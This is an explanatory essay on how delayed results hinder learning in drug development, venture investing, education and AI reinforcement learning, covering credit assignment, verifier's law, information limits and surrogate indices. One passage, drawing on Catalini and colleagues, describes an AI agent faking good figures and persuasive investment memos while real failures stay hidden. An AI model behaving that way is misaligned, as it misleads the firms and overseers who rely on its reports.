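# Verification delay and credit assignment in professions where results come late

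## Why results that arrive late are hard to learn from

Verification delay is the time between a decision and when someone can check its result. A programmer can test a changed line of code within seconds. People who develop drugs, invest in young companies, teach small children or reorganise government departments wait years, and by then many other things have happened too. The delay now has practical importance in artificial intelligence because developers improve AI models in good part by letting them attempt tasks and adjusting them according to the results. Researchers disagree about how far that method can go when a result takes a decade.

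The cholesterol drug Lipitor is a fairly typical case, apart from its success. The drug company Warner-Lambert hired the chemist Bruce Roth in 1982, and he first made the molecule, atorvastatin, in 1985 (Luiggi, *Lipitor Patent Expires*). The company began human trials in 1990 and started selling the drug in 1997 (Wilson, 2009, *A Chemical Bestseller*). Those first trials showed that atorvastatin lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, more than competing drugs did, but not whether it prevented heart disease. One trial that addressed that question, ASCOT-LLA, compared atorvastatin with a placebo in people with high blood pressure. Recruitment ran from 1998 to 2002, according to a later study of ASCOT patients, *The relationship of baseline high-sensitivity C-reactive protein with incident cardiovascular events*. The investigators stopped the trial early, after a median of 3.3 years, because the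 drug had cut the risk of cardiovascular events by 36 percent relative to placebo (*Vascular memory*). That result came at least sixteen years after Roth made the molecule.

It is not obvious what Roth or his employer should have learned from atorvastatin's success. Wilson describes how the company dropped its first choice of compound because of a patent problem, and how animal studies then suggested that atorvastatin would work no better than drugs already on the market. The company went ahead anyway. Roth himself says that in 1982 it was unclear whether lowering cholesterol would benefit anyone. So the success was due partly to his chemistry, but also to a legal accident, managers who pressed on despite discouraging data, and a whole field's bet on cholesterol. One success, however large, cannot show whether those managers should disregard discouraging animal studies next time.

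### Learning from outcomes

Outcome-based training adjusts a model, or a person's habits, according to how actions turned out rather than how they looked at the time. Its main technical form is reinforcement learning. A program called the agent observes a situation and takes an action. The situation changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training shifts it towards actions that led to more reward. An episode is one attempt at a task, from first action to final result, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it.

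Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for what the agent tries to make large, the return from step *t* onwards:

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward at step *k*, *T* is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. When the only result comes at the end, every $R_k$ except the last is zero, and the learner has to judge every earlier decision by that one number. *T* counts decisions, not time, so a chess game that takes an afternoon can have a far longer horizon than a ten-year investment in which the investor decides once and then waits.

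For language models, the most productive version has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task whose success a program can check automatically, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code with a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This depends on a quick check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei sets the standard at a few seconds per solution, and contrasts such tasks with a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which is quick to propose but would take years to test on a population. It also helps a great deal if the task is replayable, meaning that the trainer can restart it from the same point and compare different actions, which was impossible with Roth's choice of molecule in 1985.

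### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions deserve credit or blame for a result. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the problem its classic statement in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A chess program can check whether it won, but the win followed a vast number of internal decisions, so Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only when the decisions are largely independent of one another. Minsky thought that machines built that way were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

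Minsky's cautionary example was a program by a researcher named Friedberg that was meant to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and recorded success or failure. Each success counted in favour of every instruction in the position where it stood. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together, so scoring each instruction separately is mostly meaningless. Friedberg's machine learned little even though it got each result as soon as the program had run.

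Minsky favoured breaking a task into subgoals and rewarding those. He admired Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned during the game instead of waiting for the result. At each move it compared its direct evaluation of the position with the evaluation it reached by looking several moves ahead, and it used the difference to improve its direct evaluations. A company does something similar when it judges a new heart drug by its effect on cholesterol, but the rules of checkers determine which positions can follow a move, while no comparable rule guarantees that lowering cholesterol will prevent heart attacks.

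Pignatelli and colleagues restate the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome "from a finite amount of experience". The limit matters because it is hard to tell a lucky result from a skilled one after only a few cases. With unlimited experience, chance would average out and the influence of each decision would eventually show.

### Five difficulties that go by one name

People who complain that a profession gives slow feedback may mean any of five problems. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would still be hard if the decision-maker could see the eventual result the next morning and nothing else changed.

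Spotify, the audio streaming company, faces a problem in which calendar delay is almost the only difficulty. Its engineers wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to over the following 60 days, but a newly released show has no such data. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) models the problem so that the pace of decisions (how many users get a recommendation each day) can vary separately from the pace of results (how many days pass before the outcome is known). More users do not shorten the wait, so for the first two months the system has no complete outcomes, whether it has made a thousand recommendations or a hundred million. The rest of the problem is easy, because each recommendation is a single decision and there are so many of them that individual whims average out.

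Minsky's problem arises when many decisions precede one result, and Friedberg's program shows that it persists even when feedback is instant. Delay can make it worse. In *Is O(log N) practical?*, Kang and Kumar give the example of a doctor who cannot tell whether a patient's improvement comes from the current treatment or is the late effect of an earlier one. They studied learners that receive late, unlabeled rewards and must guess which decision produced each one from how long rewards usually take. Under some technical assumptions, they proved that any learning method that would otherwise keep its losses under control fails if the assumed delays are even slightly wrong. The exception is a special class of problems in which making the best choice provides enough information to rule out every rival hypothesis. Getting results the next morning would let the doctor match each effect to its treatment,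 but it would not help a team identify which of its four hundred decisions contributed to one approved drug.

Independent cases are also scarce. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025 and 388 over five years, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026*. These figures leave out failed drugs, which are also cases, but even with them the total is tiny compared with the number of attempts a model can make at coding problems. In venture investment, a few companies account for most of the money. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly monitor from a data firm and the American venture industry's trade association, found that two companies, xAI and Wiz, made up 81.2 percent of the value of all exits (sales and stock-market listings) in the first quarter of 2026. An investor studying that quarter to learn what makes an investment profitable would be learning mainly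 from two examples. Faster results would let each person see more cases in a career, but they would not increase the number of diseases, ministries or companies of that size.

Luck and outside events add noise even where cases are plentiful and the comparison is fair. Project STAR, an American experiment, randomly assigned children to classes of different sizes. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) found no significant effect of class size on their earnings at age 27, but the estimate was imprecise, so smaller classes may have had no effect or may have helped somewhat. Adult earnings also depend on health, family, the local job market and many other things that a kindergarten does not control, and the earnings would vary just as much if a headteacher could see them the next day.

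Conditions may also change before the result arrives. The median venture fund launched in 2019 had returned 22 cents for each dollar invested by 2024, compared with 47 cents for 2016 funds at the same age. *VC investors' $200 billion hole* (Invezz, 2026) attributes the difference mostly to companies waiting longer before a sale or listing, rather than to investors making worse choices. An investor who had learned from the 2016 funds would have applied those lessons to a market that paid out more slowly. Funds from the same year also face the same market, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent cases.

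Minsky had already seen that noise and change pull in opposite directions. He described a simple learner that keeps a running average of its results, in which each result counts for θ times as much as the one after it, with θ between 0 and 1. If the true chance of success is *p*, the learner's estimate scatters around it with variance

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{1-\theta}{1+\theta}$$

With θ at 0.9, the learner relies on roughly its last ten results, and if the true success rate is 50 percent, its estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. With θ at 0.99, the error falls to about 3.5 points, but the learner relies on roughly its last hundred results. A chess program can easily collect that many, but someone who gets one result a year would need a century, and the early results would reflect conditions that no longer hold. Getting results the next morning would remove most of the staleness,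 but a person with few cases would still have to choose between a noisy estimate from recent results and a steadier one that relies on older results.

### How long the delays are

The measured length of a drug programme depends on where the count starts. The median time for clinical development, from the first test in a human to approval, was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials for drug makers. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so it has not been falling steadily. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a similar total of about 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020: 2.3 for phase I, 3.6 for phase II, 3.3 for phase III and 1.3 for the regulator's review. Counting from a company's first financing gives a longer median, 13.5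 years in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, although that study covers only nine companies. All these measures end at approval, which for Lipitor came before the ASCOT-LLA result.

The natural stopping point for a venture fund is the day its investors have their money back. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Shows Steady Rebound in Early 2026* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the funds raised in 2017 and 2018 had reached that point by early 2026. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* similarly reports that investors have held nearly half of all unicorns, private companies worth a billion dollars or more, for at least nine years.

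| Decision | What counts as the result | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a piece of software | An automatic test passes or fails | A few seconds | Wei |
| Drug programme | Approval, counted from the first human test | Median of 10 years in 2025 | IQVIA |
| Venture fund | Investors have their money back | More than 7 years for most funds raised in 2017 and 2018 | Crowdfund Insider |
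| Kindergarten class | Pupils' earnings at age 27 | About 21 years | Chetty and colleagues |
| Civil-service reform | No agreed event | No standard figure | None |

The last row has no number because it is unclear what the number would measure. A regulator either approves a drug or does not, and a fund either pays out or does not. But a ministry that changes how it recruits keeps working under new governments and budgets, and there is no particular day on which the reform has succeeded or failed.

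### Five positions

Some think the delay limits training, because trainers cannot train well what they cannot check quickly. Wei calls a version of this "verifier's law". Others reply that nobody has to wait, because trainers can replace the late result with a surrogate, an early measure with some argument or evidence that effects on it predict effects on the late result. Some would train on the late results directly, using the many past decisions whose results are already known and adding new ones as they come in. Others expect skill from quick tasks such as mathematics and programming to carry over to slow ones, which would then need little training of their own. Still others would rely on foresight judgement, which means rating a decision before anyone knows the result, rather than hindsight judgement, which means rating it after the result is known or has been simulated.

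Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can investigate. Surrogates are useful only if they still predict the final outcome once people start aiming at them. A drug company that aims to lower LDL may find a molecule that does so but does nothing for the heart. Training on late results needs enough cases, and 79 launches a year may or may not be enough. The hope of transfer depends on whether being good at tasks with a quick check makes a person or a model better at tasks without one. The remaining dispute is whether training on long-run results is desirable. A system that is rewarded for bringing about results many years ahead may learn to plan that far ahead, and some researchers would rather not build one even with enough data.

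## The case that slow results limit what AI can be trained to do

People who expect AI training to be harder in professions where results come late usually start with mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning has brought quick progress. In 2025 Wei generalized this pattern as verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He went further and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

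### Verifier's law

Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse, not only to sort into right and wrong. He argues that these matter because a neural network learns through many small adjustments. When a task meets the conditions, a trainer can make many adjustments, each based on a strong signal. With the bison-and-broccoli diet, the trainer would wait years to make the first adjustment.

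Slow professions do not all fail the same conditions:

| Wei's condition | Coding problem with tests | Drug programme | Civil-service reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, about ten years | No, and there is no agreed end date |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Some, at great expense | Hardly, since a country has one civil service |
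| The verdict tracks quality | Yes, if the tests are thorough | Fairly well, after large trials | Unclear |
| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by averaging many attempts | Partly, by size of effect | No |

The main trouble with drug programmes is speed and expense, whereas faster results would do little to make civil-service reform a good training task.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). But he adds that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. So the record provides a lot of evidence about quick tasks but little about slow ones. AI may be bad at slow tasks, or hardly anyone may have tested it on them.

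He also thinks people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Checking a competition answer is trivial with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read the code line by line. But someone has to write the key or the tests first, and for a new drug the correct answers aren't known yet.

### At most one bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more quantitative argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures what a model could learn from its results in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then finding out whether it succeeded gives on average

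$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is 50 percent. At 10 percent it is 0.47 bits and at 1 percent only 0.08, because a learner who expects failure and sees failure has found out very little.

Ord compares this with pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Each token can carry up to about 16 bits of information at the start, and about 3 later, when the model can already guess most of what comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single bit. Ord guessed that the figure was a million tokens for the long software tasks at the frontier when he was writing. Reinforcement learning on those tasks would then provide about a millionth as much information as pre-training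 for the same amount of computing. He expects the ratio to get worse as tasks get longer, and cites software entrepreneur Steve Newman's point that a model training on month-long projects would get only one bit a month.

Drug development results provide little information by this measure. If a company runs 100 programmes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the results together carry at most 100 × 0.469, or about 47 bits. At 3 bits per token, a language model gets as much from about 16 tokens of ordinary text, or roughly a dozen words. The figure would be lower if the company could already tell its better prospects from its worse ones, because the results would then surprise it less.

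Drug results fall far short of the ideal case, in which each bit rules out half the remaining hypotheses and 47 bits are enough to pick out one from 140 trillion. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new way of choosing compounds raises its success rate from 10 to 15 percent. If it does, 100 programmes will supply on average about 1.8 bits of evidence for it, which corresponds to odds of between three and four to one. Nearly all the other information in the results is about which particular compounds happened to work.

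Only part of Ord's argument applies to slow professions. His million-to-one ratio is about computing, and a drug company waiting for a trial is not short of computing power. The limit on information per result does apply, because it does not depend on how the learner works or how much hardware it has.

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and real training may fall well short of them with either method. He accepts that graded scores could raise the limit, and that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He concludes that there is room for arguments based on these limits "to carry a lot less weight than they initially suggest." His best guess is that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth but lacks breadth. That would be a problem for anyone hoping that a model trained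 to program well would also be good at developing drugs, but it would not mean that no model can be trained to develop drugs well.

How much a learner loses by seeing only the final result also depends on the task, and even over a long horizon it may lose little. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a theoretical study, identifies conditions under which a learner needs about as many attempts with one final score as it would with a score at every step. It also proves that some tasks take more attempts when the learner sees only the final score.

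### Tasks that nobody can replay

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that a quick, reliable check is not enough to train AI on a task. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he says the task also has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can replay it at once. His example is computer use, where AI systems operate websites and applications as a person would. It is easy to check whether such a system ordered the right item or submitted a tax return, yet progress had been much slower than in coding. Patel allows for several causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data, but he thinks people underrate the need for tasks to be grindable.

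Replay makes credit assignment much easier. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each try to add the same missing feature to the same program. Of the 400 that read the tests first, 250 succeed, compared with only 50 of the other 600. Since they all faced the same problem, the difference must come from what they did, apart from some luck, so training can reward reading the tests first. Nobody can run this comparison on Amazon's live checkout page, because Amazon would detect the thousand bots and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but Patel describes this as slow, laborious work, at least until AI systems can build them.

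Patel sees no such solution for other work. He asks how anyone would train an AI to build a business, win court cases, trade profitably for a day or help a candidate win an election. Each attempt has to happen in the real world, and the result may take months or years. A founder who opens with the wrong price cannot go back and try another under the same conditions, let alone a thousand others. Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as much as people do from each training example, so they need repetition more. He also doubts that practice on replayable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be replayed.

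One of Patel's examples, trading, involves no long delay. A trader knows by the evening whether the day was profitable, but cannot trade the same day again with the same prices and news to see whether another strategy would have done better. Patel's problem is therefore separate from Newman's, because work can be impossible to replay even when its results come quickly.

Replay isn't always necessary, either. Patel describes a model in the coding tool Cursor that suggests edits and learns from which ones programmers accept. None of those programmers will be in exactly the same situation twice, but Cursor gets over 400 million requests a day, so the differences between situations average out. Spotify could learn about podcasts in a similar way once its 60 days had passed. Learning is hard when there is neither replay nor a large number of cases to learn from, and a new space-launch company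 is a very clear example.

Patel suggests a way round this, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of its surroundings and practise in it. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play each, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. He calls extending this to the real world much more speculative, since the world is far harder to simulate than a game. A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build AI products, similarly warned that faithful copies of an environment are expensive and that their imperfections bias the training. For example, a model that practised on simulated elections would learn to win over the voters its builders imagined, who might differ from real voters.

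### Waiting as a cost

Economists have tried to put a price on slow feedback. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents do more and more of the work and people have to verify it. The cost of verifying a task is

$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S_{nm}}$$

where *w* is the wage of the expert who verifies, $t_{fb}$ is the feedback latency (the time until the truth about the outcome comes out) and $S_{nm}$ is the expert's stock of experience. They put experience in the denominator because they think a seasoned expert can often foresee how something will turn out without waiting for it. A firm can afford to verify a task only if $c_H$ is below its verification budget, which depends on how much is at stake and who is liable.

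If an expert earns 100 dollars an hour and has an experience level of 1, a result that arrives after an hour costs 100 dollars to verify. With the same expert, a result that takes eight years (about 70,000 hours) costs about 7 million dollars. Counting only working hours, at 2,000 a year, it costs 1.6 million. Hiring a more experienced expert may not lower the cost. If wages rise faster than experience, for example as experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much, and the cost of verification doubles.

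Catalini and colleagues say that the cost of verification includes both the hours spent checking and "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected". A venture investor who approves a deal that lasts eight years is answerable for it the whole time, even if the active work takes an afternoon a month.

Whether that liability grows in proportion to the delay depends on the decision. Suppose an expert guarantees one decision that has a 10 percent chance of losing a million dollars. If the result is known tomorrow, the expected loss is 100,000 dollars. If the result and any loss come in eight years, the expected loss is about 68,000 dollars in today's money at 5 percent interest, so the delay makes the guarantee cheaper rather than 70,000 times more expensive. The expert may have to keep money in reserve for all eight years, which costs more the longer it lasts, but that cost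 depends on the size of the reserve and not on the expert's hourly wage.

Repeated decisions fit the formula better. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent with a hidden flaw to make 100 decisions a year. If the firm finds the flaw after one year, it has 100 bad decisions to deal with, and after eight years it has 800. The damage grows with the delay, so the formula has roughly the right shape for repeated decisions, but it greatly overstates the cost of a single one. In either case, the 70,000-fold increase follows from an assumption of the model and is not an estimate of actual costs.

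Catalini and colleagues' account of budgets also allows for slow work that people verify well. They expect firms to pay for expert checking where the law makes failure expensive, such as in healthcare, finance and defence. Drug development takes about ten years, and regulators still insist on checking it. Corporate strategy, economic policy and venture investment also take years, but Catalini and colleagues think checking them is prohibitively expensive.

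Catalini and colleagues also write that work in these unchecked fields is "dangerously easy to fake", a claim that does not depend on the exact formula. An AI agent can produce good quarterly figures and persuasive arguments while the real failure stays hidden for years. Ord is concerned that slow tasks give a trainer too little information, whereas here the trainer gets plenty of information about the wrong thing. A model that a company rewarded for convincing investment memos would learn to make its memos convincing, whether or not the investments were sound. Catalini and colleagues compare the danger to bankers selling complex mortgage securities before the crash of 2008, when financial products had developed faster than anyone's ability to check them. They also fear that automation will remove the junior work through which people become experts.

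This argument suggests that deployment is riskier, but it doesn't show that training is impossible. An agent could be quite good at venture investment, but its owners would still be unable to tell it from one that only sounds good.

### How much one bit is worth

If information were as scarce as Ord's ratio suggests, progress should have slowed as developers moved to longer tasks. Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* addresses this puzzle in response to Patel, who had offered an award for the best explanation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a partial explanation in its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. It thinks that the data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited, and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

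Trainers may also be able to get more than one bit out of an attempt. The ASCOT-LLA trial estimated how large atorvastatin's benefit was, which is more informative than knowing only that the drug worked. If every drug programme ended with one of ten equally likely grades, 100 programmes would carry up to 332 bits instead of 47. Ord doubts that finer grading helps much beyond that. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he suspects that a model could use only a few of them.

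The larger gain would come from using the information in an attempt besides its score. The speaker at AI Engineer complained that reducing a rich interaction to one number discards much of what could explain which decisions were useful. A failed drug programme, for example, produces thousands of patient records and data on side effects and dosing, which may show that the molecule was fine but the dose was too low. Patel is hopeful about on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has been through a long piece of work serves as teacher to the same model without that experience. The trainer compares their predictions token by token, which gives the student a dense signal without a final score. But the student can learn only what the teacher has worked out, so if the teacher misread why the drug failed, the student will learn the same mistake.

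The relevance of the bits also matters. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay whose author at first accepted Ord's reasoning, observes that reinforcement learning often improves a language model strongly within as few as ten updates, while pre-training achieves almost nothing in ten. The essay attributes this to most of the information in text being irrelevant to any particular task. Predicting the next word of a forum post teaches a model a little about everything, while a success or failure in reinforcement learning bears directly on what the trainer wants.

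Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, report an experiment that fits this explanation. They added 13 new parameters to a language model that already had about 7.6 billion, and trained only the new ones. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning on school-level word problems raised the model's score from 76 to 91 percent, while training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83. They interpret this as a difference in how much the model has to absorb. Imitation makes it learn every detail of a solution, relevant or not, and 13 parameters are too few to store all that detail. Rewards pick out the useful habits, because over many attempts only those are consistently associated with success.

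The size of the gain on word problems is a little uncertain. The same untrained model scored 88 percent on that test in a second set of runs with a different setup, so part of the improvement may have come from learning how to present an answer. On a broader set of six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters still raised the average score from 40 to 50 percent, while training all the parameters raised it to 55 percent.

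So a bit about success can be worth far more than a bit of text, and comparing 47 bits with a dozen words understates the value of drug results. But these findings help slow professions less than they help mathematics. Morris and colleagues trained their model on 7,500 word problems, with four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, or 90,000 attempts in all. If one drug programme in ten succeeds, the 79 launches of 2025 correspond to about 790 programmes, and at that rate it would take more than a century to collect 90,000 results. A model might need far fewer, but drug results are also much harder to learn from, because a drug can fail after a series of good decisions, while a correct answer to a word problem comes from how the model worked it out, unless it was a lucky guess.

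*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also stresses that the method works only on a model that is already strong, because a few bits of information can change it only slightly. The model has to succeed some of the time before there is anything to reward. Morris and colleagues mention that their model may have seen similar problems during pre-training. It is hard to say whether today's models are close enough to being good drug developers or investors for a few bits to be enough, since finding out would take the same slow results.

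### Slow and scarce

Newman's remark about one bit per month holds for a trainer who runs one project at a time. A trainer who starts 10,000 month-long projects on the same day gets up to 10,000 bits when the month ends. Running that many projects would be expensive, but the delay would still be a month.

The same goes for longer delays. If an industry starts 100 drug programmes every year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, it receives up to 47 bits of information a year once the first results are in, whether each programme takes one year or ten. The number of programmes matters, and so does how much luck affects each result. Much of what Ord and Patel say about slow work is really about work that is scarce or that nobody can repeat.

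Delay itself does limit learning, because it reduces what Wei calls speed of iteration. Learning from results usually takes several rounds of trying something, seeing how it went and changing the method. More cases make each round more informative, but they do not add rounds. A chess program can complete thousands of rounds in a day. A drug company that waits for approval before it changes its methods completes three in thirty years, however many compounds it tests in each.

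## The case for early measures that stand in for late results

A drug company that learns only from approvals gets about three rounds of learning in thirty years. If it could learn the same things from a blood test after six months, it would get sixty. Supporters of early measures think people in slow professions should look for such measures instead of waiting. Cancer researchers already judge treatments by tumour size before they know how long patients live, and web companies judge changes to their sites by a week or two of clicks. But it is hard to know when an early measure supports the same conclusions as the late result.

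### When an early measure is good enough

The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the standard answer in 1989. An early measure is a valid surrogate if, once someone knows it, knowing the treatment as well adds nothing to a prediction of the late result. Suppose two otherwise similar people have the same cholesterol level after a year, and only one of them took a cholesterol drug. If cholesterol is a perfect surrogate, both have the same chance of a heart attack, and a doctor who found out which of them took the drug could not improve on that prediction. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, write the criterion as

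$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

where *W* is the treatment, *Y* the late result, *S* the early measure and *X* whatever was on record about the person beforehand. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same".

An early measure can fail this test in two ways. The more obvious is that the treatment also affects the late result by another route, for example by damaging the liver. The other is that the early measure and the late result share a hidden cause. Suppose the drug works only by lowering cholesterol, but some people eat well, which lowers their cholesterol and also protects their hearts in other ways. If two people have the same low cholesterol and only one took the drug, the other probably eats better and so has a lower risk. Knowing who took the drug therefore improves the doctor's prediction, even though the drug has no other effect.

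A single early measure can rarely stand in for a late result. Athey and colleagues argue that several together have a better chance, because they can capture more of the ways a treatment works. In their example of online advertising, clicks alone can be a misleading early measure of sales. People who clicked on past advertisements were probably more likely to buy the product, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. Adding the time they spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, since most of them leave quickly.

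### Building a surrogate index

Someone who has just tested a new job-training programme knows who took part and how they did in the first year, but not how they will be doing in ten. Athey and colleagues fill the gap with a second set of data on people whose late results have already come in, even if nobody recorded what treatment they had. Their method has three steps. The researcher first uses the older data to fit a model that predicts the late result from the early measures and the background information:

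$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researcher then applies the model to each person in the new experiment, which replaces each missing late result with a forecast. Finally, the researcher averages the forecasts in each group and takes the difference:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{\text{treated}} \mu(S_i,X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{\text{control}} \mu(S_i,X_i)$$

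Here $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of people in the treated and control groups.

Suppose the older records show that each extra month of work in the first year is associated with 400 dollars more in annual earnings ten years later, and each extra dollar of hourly pay at the end of that year with 1,000 dollars more. The new programme raises months worked by 1.5 and hourly pay by 40 cents, so the index predicts a gain of 1.5 × 400 + 0.40 × 1,000, or 1,000 dollars a year. If the programme helps people only by getting them into work sooner and at better pay, and if early work and pay are linked to their later earnings as they were in the older records, then the true effect is also 1,000 dollars, and the researcher knows it nine years early. The weights come from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether months or pay matter more.

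Athey and colleagues prove that the forecast is right on average under three assumptions. The first is unconfounded treatment, which means that the treated and control groups differed at the start only in recorded background and by chance. Random assignment ensures this. The second is surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion. The third is comparability, which means that people with the same early measures and background have the same late result, on average, in the new experiment as in the older data. Comparability would fail if the job market had changed so that a first job no longer led to a second. A forecast of venture returns fitted on funds from 2016 might fail in the same way for funds from 2019, since companies now wait longer before a sale or listing.

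These assumptions are strong, and the two data sets cannot show whether they hold. To test surrogacy, researchers have to observe both the treatment and the late result for the same people, and they use an index because they cannot do that yet.

### How a forecast can have the wrong sign

Suppose a streaming service tests a feature that automatically starts the next episode. The feature raises the early measure, hours watched in the first month, by 10 hours. In past data, each extra hour was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of the customer still subscribing a year later, so the predicted gain is 5 points. But the feature also irritates people, which viewing hours don't measure, and the irritation lowers the chance by 8 points, so the true effect is a loss of 3 points (5 − 8).

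Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the early measure, and the early measure is correlated with better late results, yet the treatment makes the late result worse. A bigger experiment would not help, because even with ten million customers the index would still predict a gain of 5 points. The smaller margin of error would make the service more confident in the wrong answer. The service would need a measure of the irritation, such as complaints.

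The paradox can also arise when the treatment does no direct harm. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that people with more free time both watch more and are more likely to keep their subscriptions. A change might greatly increase viewing among people who would have stayed anyway, while slightly reducing it among people close to leaving. Suppose 80 customers out of 100 watch two hours more and stay regardless, while the other 20 watch one hour less, making each 5 percentage points more likely to leave. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours, but the service can expect to lose one more customer. An index that assumed the same relationship between viewing and retention for everybody would have predicted a gain in retention.

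### Two tests on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an experiment whose late results were already known. Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) was a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work, and the research organisation MDRC assigned people to it at random in the late 1980s. In Riverside county, 4,405 people got the programme and 1,040 did not. It raised participants' employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years (36 quarters).

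Athey and colleagues then asked what someone with only the first few quarters of Riverside data would have predicted. Their older data covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored which of these people had taken part in GAIN. The table compares the index with a naive forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of Riverside data | Naive forecast (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
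|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

Using only the first six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The naive forecast was nearly double the actual result. Riverside had pressed people to take any job they could find, so the effect was large at first and then faded. The index accounts for this fading because it uses records from the other counties to estimate how much early employment carries over into later years.

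The index was also more precise than the nine-year measurement. Athey and colleagues report that its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, was 35 percent smaller. Much of what happens to people's jobs after the first 18 months is luck unrelated to the programme, and the index leaves it out. A good early measure can therefore help with noise as well as delay. But the gain in precision is only real if surrogacy holds, because the index also leaves out any later effects of the programme's own.

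The match is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average and account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions, since they had the late results. Surrogacy clearly failed with three quarters of data but looked fine with six. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had employment rates about one point below those of people elsewhere with the same early record, too large a gap to be chance. A gap that is the same for everyone doesn't bias the estimated effect, because it shifts both groups' forecasts equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. That may be why the index worked anyway, but nobody could have counted on it in advance. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data would be compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

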